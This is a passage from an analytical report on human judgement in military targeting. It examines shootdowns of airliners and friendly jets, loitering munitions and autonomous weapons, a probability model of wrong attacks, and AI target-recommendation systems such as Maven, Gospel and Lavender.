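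The crews also made opposite mistakes. The *Vincennes*'s crew would have done better to trust their computers, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on their data alone. The *Gettysburg*'s crew trusted equipment that was failing. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have helped one ship and harmed the other. It would have been more useful to check one independent fact before firing, such as the aircraft's altitude in 1988 or whether the IFF was working in 2024.

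An officer on the *Vincennes* stood up and correctly suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him but carried on, and the launch went ahead. The internal voice circuit was so crowded that people struggled to get information across, while the petty officer reporting the descent used every gap to repeat himself.

Something similar may have happened on the *Gettysburg*. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary, says that an operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer system. This account is less certain than the official findings, but it fits the complaint about forceful backup. In both accounts, the warning was too easy to miss and the launch could proceed without anyone answering it.

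The official verdicts differ more than the two captains' conduct does. Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him and found he had acted prudently. The later investigators judged Hodges by the "totality of information available" to him. Rogers would have fared much worse by that standard, because the consoles around him showed the aircraft's true altitude.

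## Missile crews cut off from the wider air picture

On the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, the evidence against firing was already on board. But the crew of a mobile missile launcher on land may be three or four people with one small radar. Much of the information that could help them tell an airliner from an attacker, such as flight plans and data from larger radars, has to come from elsewhere. Without it, even a careful crew may be unable to judge what they are about to shoot at.

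### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Buk is a Soviet-designed system that a battery normally operates as a group of vehicles. One vehicle carries a search radar that scans in every direction. A command vehicle combines the radar's picture with information from higher headquarters and assigns targets to several launchers.

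Each launcher also has its own radar, so that it can keep fighting if an enemy destroys the other vehicles. When the launcher works alone, its radar searches only a sector of about 120 degrees. The crew see an object as a mark on a screen, and once they track it they can read its distance, height and speed. They can also send an IFF query, but the equipment recognises only friendly military aircraft, so it can't identify an airliner.

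Flight 17 was cruising at 33,000 feet. That was too high for a small propeller transport such as the An-26, which Ukraine's air force was using in the area, but normal for a large military jet such as the Il-76. A crew who read every number correctly could still have mistaken the airliner for a military transport. Meanwhile, the airliner was broadcasting its identity and position, and the public could follow it on flight-tracking websites.

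Dutch-led investigators traced the launcher to a Russian air defence brigade, though Russia denies any involvement. Images from that day show a single launcher travelling through separatist territory without a command vehicle or search radar, so it probably worked alone. Nobody has established whether its crew were in radio contact with someone who had a better air picture.

A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022 for their part in shooting down flight MH17. The court thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but it could not say who fired or why. Investigators suspended their work the following year without enough evidence to prosecute the crew. It is not publicly known what was on the crew's screen or whether they tried to identify the aircraft. The case shows how little a Buk crew can see when operating alone, but there is too little evidence to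 conclude that this caused the mistake.

Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board counted 160 flights over the east of the country that day before the authorities closed the remaining airspace, and concluded that Ukraine had enough reason to close it earlier.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops. It placed mobile air defence launchers around Tehran in case the United States struck back, but left the airspace over the city open. Just over four hours after the missile attack, one of those launchers, a Russian-made Tor-M1, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

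Iran's accident investigators published a factual report that July and a final report in March 2021. The fullest outside account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The Canadian team used classified intelligence but had no access to the witnesses or the launcher's recordings. Both governments had an interest in the outcome. Iran's investigators examined the operator's mistakes but treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside their remit. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was preparing to seek reparations from Iran.

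A Tor's crew have to align it with north before it can show true directions. According to Iran, the crew failed to do this after moving the launcher. The 2020 *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation* put the error at 107 degrees, while the final report put it at 105. The airliner had taken off south-east of the launcher and was flying north-west. On the operator's screen, it appeared to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, and heading towards Tehran.

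The times below are local and come from the Canadian report, which took most of them from Iran's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew move the launcher 100 metres |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:07 | The crew switch the launcher from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft and begins to classify it as a threat |
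| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to a coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's later timeline gives 43 seconds between detection and launch, including 20 after the attempted call. The timeline is probably more reliable, because it is much more detailed and because security-camera footage confirms its half-minute gap between the two launches. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the decision.

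The operator also had a chance to change his mind after firing. Experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have stopped the missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance at any time during its 17-second flight. Instead, he saw that the target was still flying and fired again.

#### What the operator expected and could have checked

Hajizadeh said units were on the highest alert, with fingers "hovering over buttons to fire". He said Iran's air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times and told every unit to be vigilant. The Americans launched no counterstrike that night, so those warnings were false. The operator may have been cut off when he needed help, but the false warnings had already misled him about what to expect.

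The misalignment affected only direction, so the launcher should still have measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly. A steady climb would have been odd for a cruise missile nearing its target. But the Canadian team could not establish how precisely this launcher measured height, so the operator may have overlooked the climb or never had a clear indication of it.

The operator's other ways of identifying the aircraft may not have worked either. Russian IFF equipment and civilian transponders often use different radio bands, and the Canadian team didn't know whether the launcher had a working IFF set. The Tor usually has a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but other lights near the horizon could have hidden them. Iran's final report describes the operator's actions but not those of the rest of the crew. The Canadian team had unconfirmed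 information that he might have trained others to use the system. If he had, inexperience would be a poor explanation.

#### Where the accounts disagree

Iran and Canada both think the operator mistook the airliner for a threat. Iran says he fired without permission, and the Canadian team found nothing to contradict this. The two governments disagree about how long his superiors had to discover the misalignment.

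Iran says the launcher lost its alignment during the 100-metre move and then stayed on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If so, nobody had much chance to notice the problem. The Canadian team found this account hard to believe. A Tor would normally make such a short move under its own power and wouldn't need realigning afterwards, and leaving it on standby made little sense during the highest alert. The team thought the launcher had probably been operating for about six hours. Nine other airliners left the airport that night before Flight 752, four of them after the supposed move. If the operator had reported any of them coming from the wrong direction, his superiors should have noticed.

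These objections to Iran's account are strong, but the Canadian alternative doesn't explain why the operator didn't fire at an earlier airliner if the launcher was on and misaligned for hours. He may have reported each one and heard from the centre that it was harmless, which would make the failed call before the launch decisive. Or Iran may be right that the radar was off. The launcher's recordings could help settle this, but Iran hasn't released them.

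Iran says the operator's message never reached the coordination centre, whose recordings contain no trace of it. The Canadian team couldn't confirm that he had tried to call. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked him. Neither the Canadian team nor Tehran's military prosecutor found evidence of jamming, so overload is more likely, either because the network lacked capacity or because the centre's staff had too much to do.

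Under the Iranian rules that World of Aviation quotes, an operator who couldn't reach the centre was not allowed to fire. A reply might well have prevented the launch, because according to the defence publisher Janes, the centre had cleared Flight 752 and might have caught the alignment error. This military clearance was the only precaution Iran applied to the flight. It was meant to help air defence units recognise airliners, but nobody outside Iran knows whether anyone told the launcher's crew about it. Iran's military later reassessed the risk and decided that no further precautions would have been necessary, a conclusion difficult to defend after 176 deaths.

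### Three American jets over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation.

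The phrase "air defenses" could mean missile batteries or fighters. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) reports that people first suspected a Patriot battery. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) attributes that detail to an American official, one of three people who knew about early reports of the incident.

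Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also pointed to a fighter, as did later reporting by the journalist Sean Naylor, summarised in Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury*. A fighter is therefore the more likely cause. But the accounts rely on unnamed people who may all have seen the same early reports, and Janes called the claim about a single F/A-18 uncorroborated.

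It is still unclear how the Kuwaitis identified the jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, and a former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence duty sends an IFF query before doing anything else. Perhaps nobody sent a query, the equipment failed, or someone on the ground had already declared the jets hostile. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American service members at a Kuwaiti port, and the Journal's sources said this had put Kuwaiti officials on edge.

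Investigators appear to have published nothing that would settle these questions. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* that the US Congressional Research Service lists the jets as friendly-fire losses, but this gives no new information about the cause.

Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames the incident on air defence units being unable to share their radar pictures. He argues that the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), an American network that connects radars and launchers, would probably have prevented the incident, and he calls for the United States to buy the system faster. In this article he says the aircraft were not hit, but in another version he says that all three went down and that Kuwaiti operators followed their procedures correctly. He gives no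 source for either account. Poor information sharing is a plausible cause, but Laird's articles are advocacy for a product and can't count as evidence that poor sharing caused this incident.

Mistaken targeting can also happen within one country's armed forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. That investigation is also still open.

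### Four failures that need different remedies

Official accounts often describe cases like these simply as misidentification. That word covers at least four different problems, and several can occur in the same accident.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A Buk launcher working alone can't recognise an airliner | Give the crew a feed of civilian flights, or close the airspace |
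| Wrong data | The Tor's screen showed Flight 752 in the wrong direction | Compare the screen with an independent source before relying on it |
| Data present but unseen | The *Vincennes*'s consoles showed the airliner climbing | Improve the display, and have a second person check the crucial fact |
| No one to ask | The Tor operator got no answer from the coordination centre | Provide a backup line, enough staff to answer it, and a way to keep the crew from firing without an answer |

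A cheap receiver that picks up airliners' broadcasts would help fill in the data a missile crew lacks, although an attacker could imitate the signal. The crew would also need to know when the feed had stopped working, as the *Gettysburg*'s data-link failures showed. Closing the airspace is more reliable. Iran may have avoided this before its attack because a closure would have warned the Americans, but that reason no longer applied once the missiles had landed.

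More data can make things worse if the launcher's own data are wrong. If the Tor operator had had a perfect list of airliners and their positions, it would have put Flight 752 to the south-east, while his screen showed an object to the south-west, where no airliner was supposed to be. He might have become even more certain that it was a missile. The list would have helped only if someone had compared it with his screen and noticed that the screen's picture was turned by 105 degrees. Any earlier departure could have served as a test, because the centre knew which runway it was leaving from and when.

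Connecting units to a shared network, as Laird recommends, could supply missing data and give crews someone to ask. But it wouldn't make an overloaded operator look at the right number, and it could spread errors faster. Iran's network had already sent false warnings of cruise missiles to all its units.

A written rule may not stop a crew from firing when it has no one to ask. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also got no reply from headquarters, but their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Tor operator fired although Iran says its rules forbade doing so without permission. A launcher that physically could not fire until the centre released it would have enforced the Iranian rule, but an enemy could then disarm it by cutting its communications. That risk is probably worth taking beside an international airport with airliners still taking off, and much harder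 to accept for a battery that expects ballistic missiles and has no civilian traffic overhead.

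## Weapons that find their target after launch

The people who launch some weapons choose a kind of target and an area to search, and the weapon attacks whatever it finds there that fits. They have no specific object to judge before launch, unlike the Tor operator who shot down Flight 752 after misjudging an object on his screen.

They have to base their judgement on four other things: the target profile, the area the weapon may search, how long it may search, and what they know about who else is in that area or might arrive. The target profile is the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal on a certain frequency.

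*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes Article 36's view that, in "any given environment", a larger area and a longer search make the result less predictable and so reduce human control. The environment matters too, since an hour's search over empty desert may be safer than a minute's search over a market.

### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Before launch, its users choose an area, a route and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy flies there, circles for up to nine hours according to its manufacturer, and dives at the source of any signal that matches. A newer version can also rank targets and move on to a secondary target if it can't find the primary one.

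The original Harpy has no mode in which an operator approves the target. The enemy's radar crew can stop an attack by turning off the radar, since the weapon can then break off its dive and go back to circling. The people who launched it usually can't stop the attack, though this may not be true of every Harpy because the manufacturer developed an add-on data link around 2000.

Few civilians own anything that transmits like an air defence radar, so the target profile is fairly narrow. But it describes only the transmitter, and the Harpy has no camera to show what is next to it. A mobile radar can also move a long way in nine hours. A commander can keep the search area away from a known hospital, but has no chance after launch to avoid one they didn't know about.

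The Harop, a later Israeli weapon, adds a camera and a two-way link. Its operator chooses the holding area, can redirect the weapon in flight, and looks at the target on video before approving the attack. The operator can also call the attack off, and according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, operators of such weapons can do this until a few seconds before impact. The Harop also has a fully automatic mode, which seems to be only for attacking radars.

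Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016, reportedly with operators in the loop. It hit six targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers. A target profile couldn't have distinguished this bus from a civilian one, because no sensor could have shown that the passengers had volunteered to fight. The Harop's operators probably couldn't tell from its camera either, so they presumably relied on intelligence from elsewhere. Brimstone, a British missile that searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles, reportedly rejects buses altogether.

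### An anti-tank shell and a naval mine

BONUS, a French and Swedish artillery shell, is a sensor-fuzed munition, meaning that its sensors trigger it when they detect a target. Gunners fire it at a place where someone has reported armoured vehicles, and it releases two submunitions overhead. These spin as they fall and scan the ground with infrared and laser sensors. If one detects a vehicle that fits its target profile, it fires a metal slug down through the roof. If it finds no such vehicle, it destroys itself.

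The gunners choose the type of shell, the aim point and the moment of firing, and nobody can stop the shell once it is fired. The manufacturers advertise a search area of up to 32,000 square metres for each submunition, a circle about 200 metres across, and the search lasts only seconds. The weak point is that the target's reported position may be out of date when the shell arrives. A shell fired from 30 km away takes more than a minute to arrive, and a vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 500 metres in one minute. The reported vehicle may have left the circle, and another may have entered it. The sensors can recognise a tank but cannot determine which side it belongs to or whether its crew are surrendering.

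A naval mine can also have a small danger area, but it stays in place until a target arrives. The American CAPTOR, now retired, was a torpedo in a container moored in deep water. It detected submarines by their sound, ignored surface ships and released the torpedo when a submarine came close enough. The navy chose the position, the acoustic profile and how long the mine would stay active, which could be months. Nobody supervised it after that. A commander who learned of a ceasefire would have had to wait for the mine to expire or send someone to clear it.

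Because there is so little chance of stopping an attack, the other precaution is to warn people away from the area. The Hague Convention of 1907 on contact mines, an older type that explodes when a ship touches it, requires states that stop watching their mines to warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless once they break loose. The warning leaves the final decision to the captain of the passing ship, an unusual but useful form of human judgement. Warnings wouldn't have worked for the Harpy, because its users are unlikely to want to reveal where it is searching.

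### South Korea's disputed sentry gun

The SGR-A1 is a fixed gun that Samsung finished developing in 2006 for border security. It detects people by their heat and movement, so it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, although it can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender. Its users decide beforehand where to put it and which area it covers.

How much a person can stop later depends on which account of the gun is right. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the gun only raises an alarm, and an operator then takes control, speaks to the person through a loudspeaker and decides whether to fire. They say at least two people, including a commander, run each gun. The operator is in the loop in this account, but only on the loop in the other one that Scharre and Horowitz found.

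Sources also disagree about where the gun was deployed. A 2010 headline in Stars and Stripes reported that armed robots had been deployed in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who cite that article, write that the armistice bans weapons there and that the army never deployed the gun in the zone, though it tried it out in Iraq and Afghanistan. The best-known example of a robot border guard therefore has almost no record of use, though this does not settle whether the gun had an automatic mode.

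The manufacturer DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II, a later South Korean gun, to carry out every step alone, including a spoken warning. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password before the gun can fire. The company says all its users have chosen this mode. If so, the buyers restored the human role for practical reasons, though no treaty required it.

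Some lawyers argue that using such a gun without an operator would always be unlawful, because it can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. Others think it could be lawful where there are no civilians, and cite the demilitarised zone. That argument depends entirely on knowing who else is there. Even the zone is an imperfect example, because a defecting North Korean soldier looks much like an attacking one to a heat sensor.

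### Estimating the risk of a wrong attack

The expected number of wrong attacks depends on the area a weapon searches, how long it searches and its target profile. Suppose a weapon searches 100 square kilometres that contain, on average, 0.02 protected objects per square kilometre. A protected object is anything the weapon must not attack, such as an ambulance, a farmer's lorry or a friendly vehicle. The weapon will encounter 100 × 0.02 = 2 of them on average. If it misclassifies 5% of them as targets, the expected number of wrong attacks is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

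If the objects are scattered at random, the chance of at least one wrong attack in n searches is

P = 1 − e^(−n × d × A × f)

where d is the density of protected objects, A the area searched and f the false-match rate. For one weapon, P is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. For 40 weapons it is 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%. A commander who accepts a one-in-ten risk each time will therefore almost certainly cause a wrong attack over a campaign.

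| Area searched by each weapon | Expected encounters | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one, 1 weapon | Chance of at least one, 40 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 2 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 98% |
| 25 km² | 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 10 km² | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 1 km² | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 4% |

Shortening the search can have the same effect as reducing the search area. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip one kilometre wide covers 100 square kilometres in an hour. If it stops after 15 minutes, it has covered 25 square kilometres, the area in the second row.

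Once a weapon has searched the whole area, more time raises the risk of a wrong attack mainly because new objects arrive. If one protected object enters the 100 square kilometres every two hours, a nine-hour search adds 4.5 encounters to the original 2, and the chance of a wrong attack rises from 9.5% to about 28%. For a mine, almost all the risk comes from new arrivals. If one protected vessel a week passes within the mine's range, and the mine misidentifies 5% of them as targets, the chance of a wrong attack within six months is about 73%.

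The calculation's assumptions won't hold exactly. It treats every match as an attack, but a single-use weapon can attack only once and may find a real target first, which would lower the risk. It also assumes that protected objects are spread evenly at random, but traffic follows roads and people gather in towns, so an average density for a whole district could badly understate the risk where the weapon searches.

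The calculation also assumes that the 40 searches are independent, but weapons with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all 40 search the same ground, encounter the same objects and classify them identically. The chance of at least one wrong attack then falls to 9.5%, the same as for one search, but any mistake is made by all 40 weapons. The expected number of false matches is still four. This may be worse for a commander, because a long run of successes would be little evidence of how the next search, over different ground, will go.

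The 5% rate is the hardest figure to replace with a real one. Kongsberg, which makes a Norwegian anti-ship missile with target recognition, says the probability of accidentally attacking a civilian ship is close to zero, but a buyer would want a number and the conditions under which it holds. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target recognition deteriorates quickly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. If the rate rose from 5% to 20% in fog, the risk for one weapon over 100 square kilometres would rise from 9.5% to 33%.

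In this formula, halving the area has the same benefit as halving the false-match rate. On the day of the attack, a commander can shrink the area but can't improve the software. Limits on area and time are therefore among the most practical tools available. SIPRI and the Red Cross, in a joint study, class them as controls on a weapon's parameters of use. A smaller area, however, requires better intelligence about where the target is.

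Finally, the calculation counts only mistaken targets. A Harpy that correctly destroys a radar beside a school adds nothing to the total.

### What loitering munitions can do and what they have done

Bode and Watts based their study on a catalogue of loitering munitions. At least 16 states had acquired these weapons, all of which had some automatic navigation. Most manufacturers said that an operator must confirm each target, and most of the weapons reportedly let the operator call off an attack. At least eight of the weapons appeared to have software for recognising targets or objects.

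Bode and Watts conclude that people still approve individual attacks in most cases, but that the weapons seem to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets alone. This is plausible for the eight weapons with recognition software. The evidence is weaker for the rest, because software that follows a vehicle an operator has marked can't necessarily find one on its own. Bode and Watts say they couldn't verify the manufacturers' descriptions.

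They also worry that the range of these weapons is growing, partly because aircraft can now launch some of them, and that anything within range might become a target. The Turkish Kargu-2 has a range of 10 km, which gives a circle of 314 square kilometres. A small quadcopter that flies for 30 minutes can't search all of that, so the area it was programmed to search is a better measure of the risk. But the whole circle matters to civilians who don't know which area that is.

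Bode and Watts recommend a binding treaty that limits the area and duration of such weapons' use and bans using them against people. They would also keep weapons that attack without approval out of populated areas. The calculation above fairly directly supports the limits on area and duration and the exclusion from populated areas. The ban on targeting people rests on moral and legal arguments that an error rate cannot settle.

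#### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many news reports named the Kargu-2 as the first weapon to hunt people by itself. The claim comes from one paragraph in a 2021 report by a UN expert panel. According to the panel, forces allied with Libya's government attacked retreating opponents in March 2020 with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

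That wording describes the weapon's programming. As Bode and Watts point out, the panel doesn't state outright that a Kargu-2 attacked in automatic mode or that it killed anyone. The description would also fit a weapon that, after losing its link, follows a target its operator has already chosen, which is a much more ordinary capability.

Statements by the manufacturer, STM, are weak evidence either way. In 2018 it advertised the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone with automatic and manual modes. After the UN report, it said that an operator always carries out the strike and that autonomy is only for navigation. Bode and Watts think that STM changed only its description of the weapon, which seems likely given the timing. CEPA, a Washington research institute, adds that the UN panel offered no evidence of automatic use, and that an engineer who worked on the Kargu said in private that it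 can't attack without supervision. The engineer would know, but has the same interest as STM. This evidence shows at most that the Kargu-2 may have been able to choose targets in 2020, not that one did so.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. Engineers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot finds a target on video and locks onto it, and software steers the drone the rest of the way even if the link fails. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukraine used terminal guidance on a large scale from 2025 on short-range FPV drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, and from 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

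There is good evidence that terminal guidance works in combat. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video of a Ukrainian drone that locks on, loses its signal and continues its attack. The Russians intercepted this video and have little reason to advertise Ukrainian technology, but one recording can't show how often the guidance succeeds. An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment gives a similar account in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The news report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* says that Ukraine has introduced dozens of such systems, some on thousands of drones, but that people in the industry think the software often needs improvement.

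These drones are semi-autonomous weapons because a person selects the target. That person still consents to the attack but may lose the ability to abort it. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and loses its link 500 metres from the target is beyond anyone's control for 18 seconds. If a civilian car pulls up beside a military lorry in that time, the pilot can't abort the attack and may not even see the car. The software could also lose the lorry behind a tree and lock onto the car. Both risks are much smaller than those of a search over 100 square kilometres, because the drone is unlikely to meet anything else on such a short path.

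It is harder to find out how many drones choose targets for themselves. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets in Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Janes also describes the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. This describes what the system can do, and the two statements together don't show whether most Hornets found their own targets or followed ones that an operator had marked. The difference matters at this scale, because if one launch in a thousand ended in a false match, there would have been about ten wrong attacks in three months.

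Several other sources suggest that people still usually choose the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. An analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says much the same about Russian drones. But the technology is changing quickly. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports a ministry's description of drones that identify military equipment from live video in their final approach. The ministry describes what the drones can do but provides no record of strikes. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles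 that can search for and choose targets.

Ukraine's policy is not entirely clear from outside. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) states that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of drones that use it at that stage. The news report on jamming gives a more plausible account, that a person has to decide on each strike.

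#### The "Terminator mode" test

There are two reports of drones killing people whom no operator had selected. The first comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, who said two years later that in a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. He was not there, and no recording exists, according to a New Scientist article reposted as *Ukraine's AI drones entered 'Terminator mode' and killed Russian soldiers* (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. The test may well have happened, since it is technically plausible, but researchers can't learn from his account what area the drones searched, what target profile they used or how many of the matches were right.

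#### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The second report has much better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) writes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

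The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas, and no drone in this one's group of about six was transmitting. The wreckage contained small Nvidia computers, which Nvidia identified from photographs. One was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

The missing antenna makes radio control very unlikely, but a drone without one could be flying to programmed coordinates. The computer is also inconclusive, since drones whose pilots choose the target can use similar hardware. The code is the strongest evidence, but outsiders know about it only from officials of a country at war with Russia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage shown in the original article came from other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Still, the parts of the account are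 consistent with each other, and it is probably right about how the drone worked.

It is less clear that the software's choice caused the deaths. According to Kramer, the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station. Nobody has shown that it mistook a person or a wall for a propane tank, so the case can't be used to estimate a false-match rate. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, using a weapon that nobody could call back, and left the software to decide which part of the station to hit. Even with a perfect target profile for propane tanks, the drone would have carried explosives towards a place full of civilians.

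Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave little evidence, because there are no operator logs or video. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception. Some of the drones failed to explode, and investigators could read a target profile directly from one of the computers, but only because it was not encrypted. No one outside the armed forces has been able to do this for the Harpy.

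## Software that recommends targets for people to approve

A Harpy or a naval mine can attack without anyone approving the particular target. By contrast, software that recommends targets does not fire weapons, and a person formally approves each attack. But the software may determine which possible targets that person sees, how they are labelled and how quickly they arrive.

Suppose a program sorts through 10,000 buildings, labels 200 of them as military and sends those to a reviewer. The reviewer decides only on those 200, and nobody may ever look at the other 9,800. The software has done most of the detecting, identifying and prioritising, which are three of the six steps in a targeting decision. The reviewer is in much the same position as a Patriot crew approving launches in semi-automatic mode.

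### Whether to judge it separately from weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, SIPRI, 2025) compares autonomous weapons with software that informs people's targeting decisions. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made in general terms beforehand, so a false identification can lead straight to an attack. When software recommends a target, someone still has to decide, so a false identification does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Armed forces can also use such software much more widely than autonomous weapons, to draw up target lists, choose munitions and assess the damage afterwards.

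These differences are a good argument for separate rules. Users of an autonomous weapon have to foresee what it will do once they activate it, and limits on area and time help them do so. Such limits wouldn't correct a false entry in a target list. Users of recommending software need to be able to challenge what it shows them, and lawyers have to settle how far those users may rely on it. States have a legal duty to review new weapons, but it is less clear whether that duty covers software that only gives advice. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats the two as distinct cases, and argues for judging particular uses of AI instead of military AI as a whole.

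Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify joint talks, separate talks or no special process, and they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. They also warn that if people passively approve the software's recommendations, it becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, groups this software with air defence systems and loitering munitions because all three keep people involved, but speed and complexity reduce the quality of their control.

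A study of human judgement would miss a lot if it left out this software, because reviewers in an office and in a missile battery both have to decide whether a machine's label is right. A treaty might well need separate rules for the software.

### How the systems turn data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, covers much more of the process, which runs roughly as follows:

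1. The system puts satellite and drone images, other sensor data and intelligence records on one map.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like military equipment, while databases supply labels for known sites.
3. An operator examines a marked object or site and either nominates it as a target or rejects it.
4. The software suggests a suitable weapon and a unit to use it.
5. Someone with the authority to do so approves the attack, and the system passes the order on.

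Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes users planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other places to attack, but a person authorises each strike. In late 2023 the Israeli army described it as a tool that quickly extracts up-to-date intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation, with the aim of a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that the system is geared towards making recommendations quickly and that little slows the step from recommendation to attack.

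Lavender recommends people as targets. Almost everything known about it comes from *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the army gave the software data about known militants and that it then scored most of Gaza's population from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those militants. Officers chose a cut-off score, and people above it became potential targets. A reviewer checked the name. Another program, Where's Daddy, used phone location data to alert operators when the person reached home, and an officer then planned the strike.

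Choosing the cut-off may be the most important human decision in this process, because lowering it could add thousands of people to the list at once, before anyone had reviewed any of them.

The army disputes this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Both sides agree that a person was involved between the software's output and the strike, but they disagree about what that person did.

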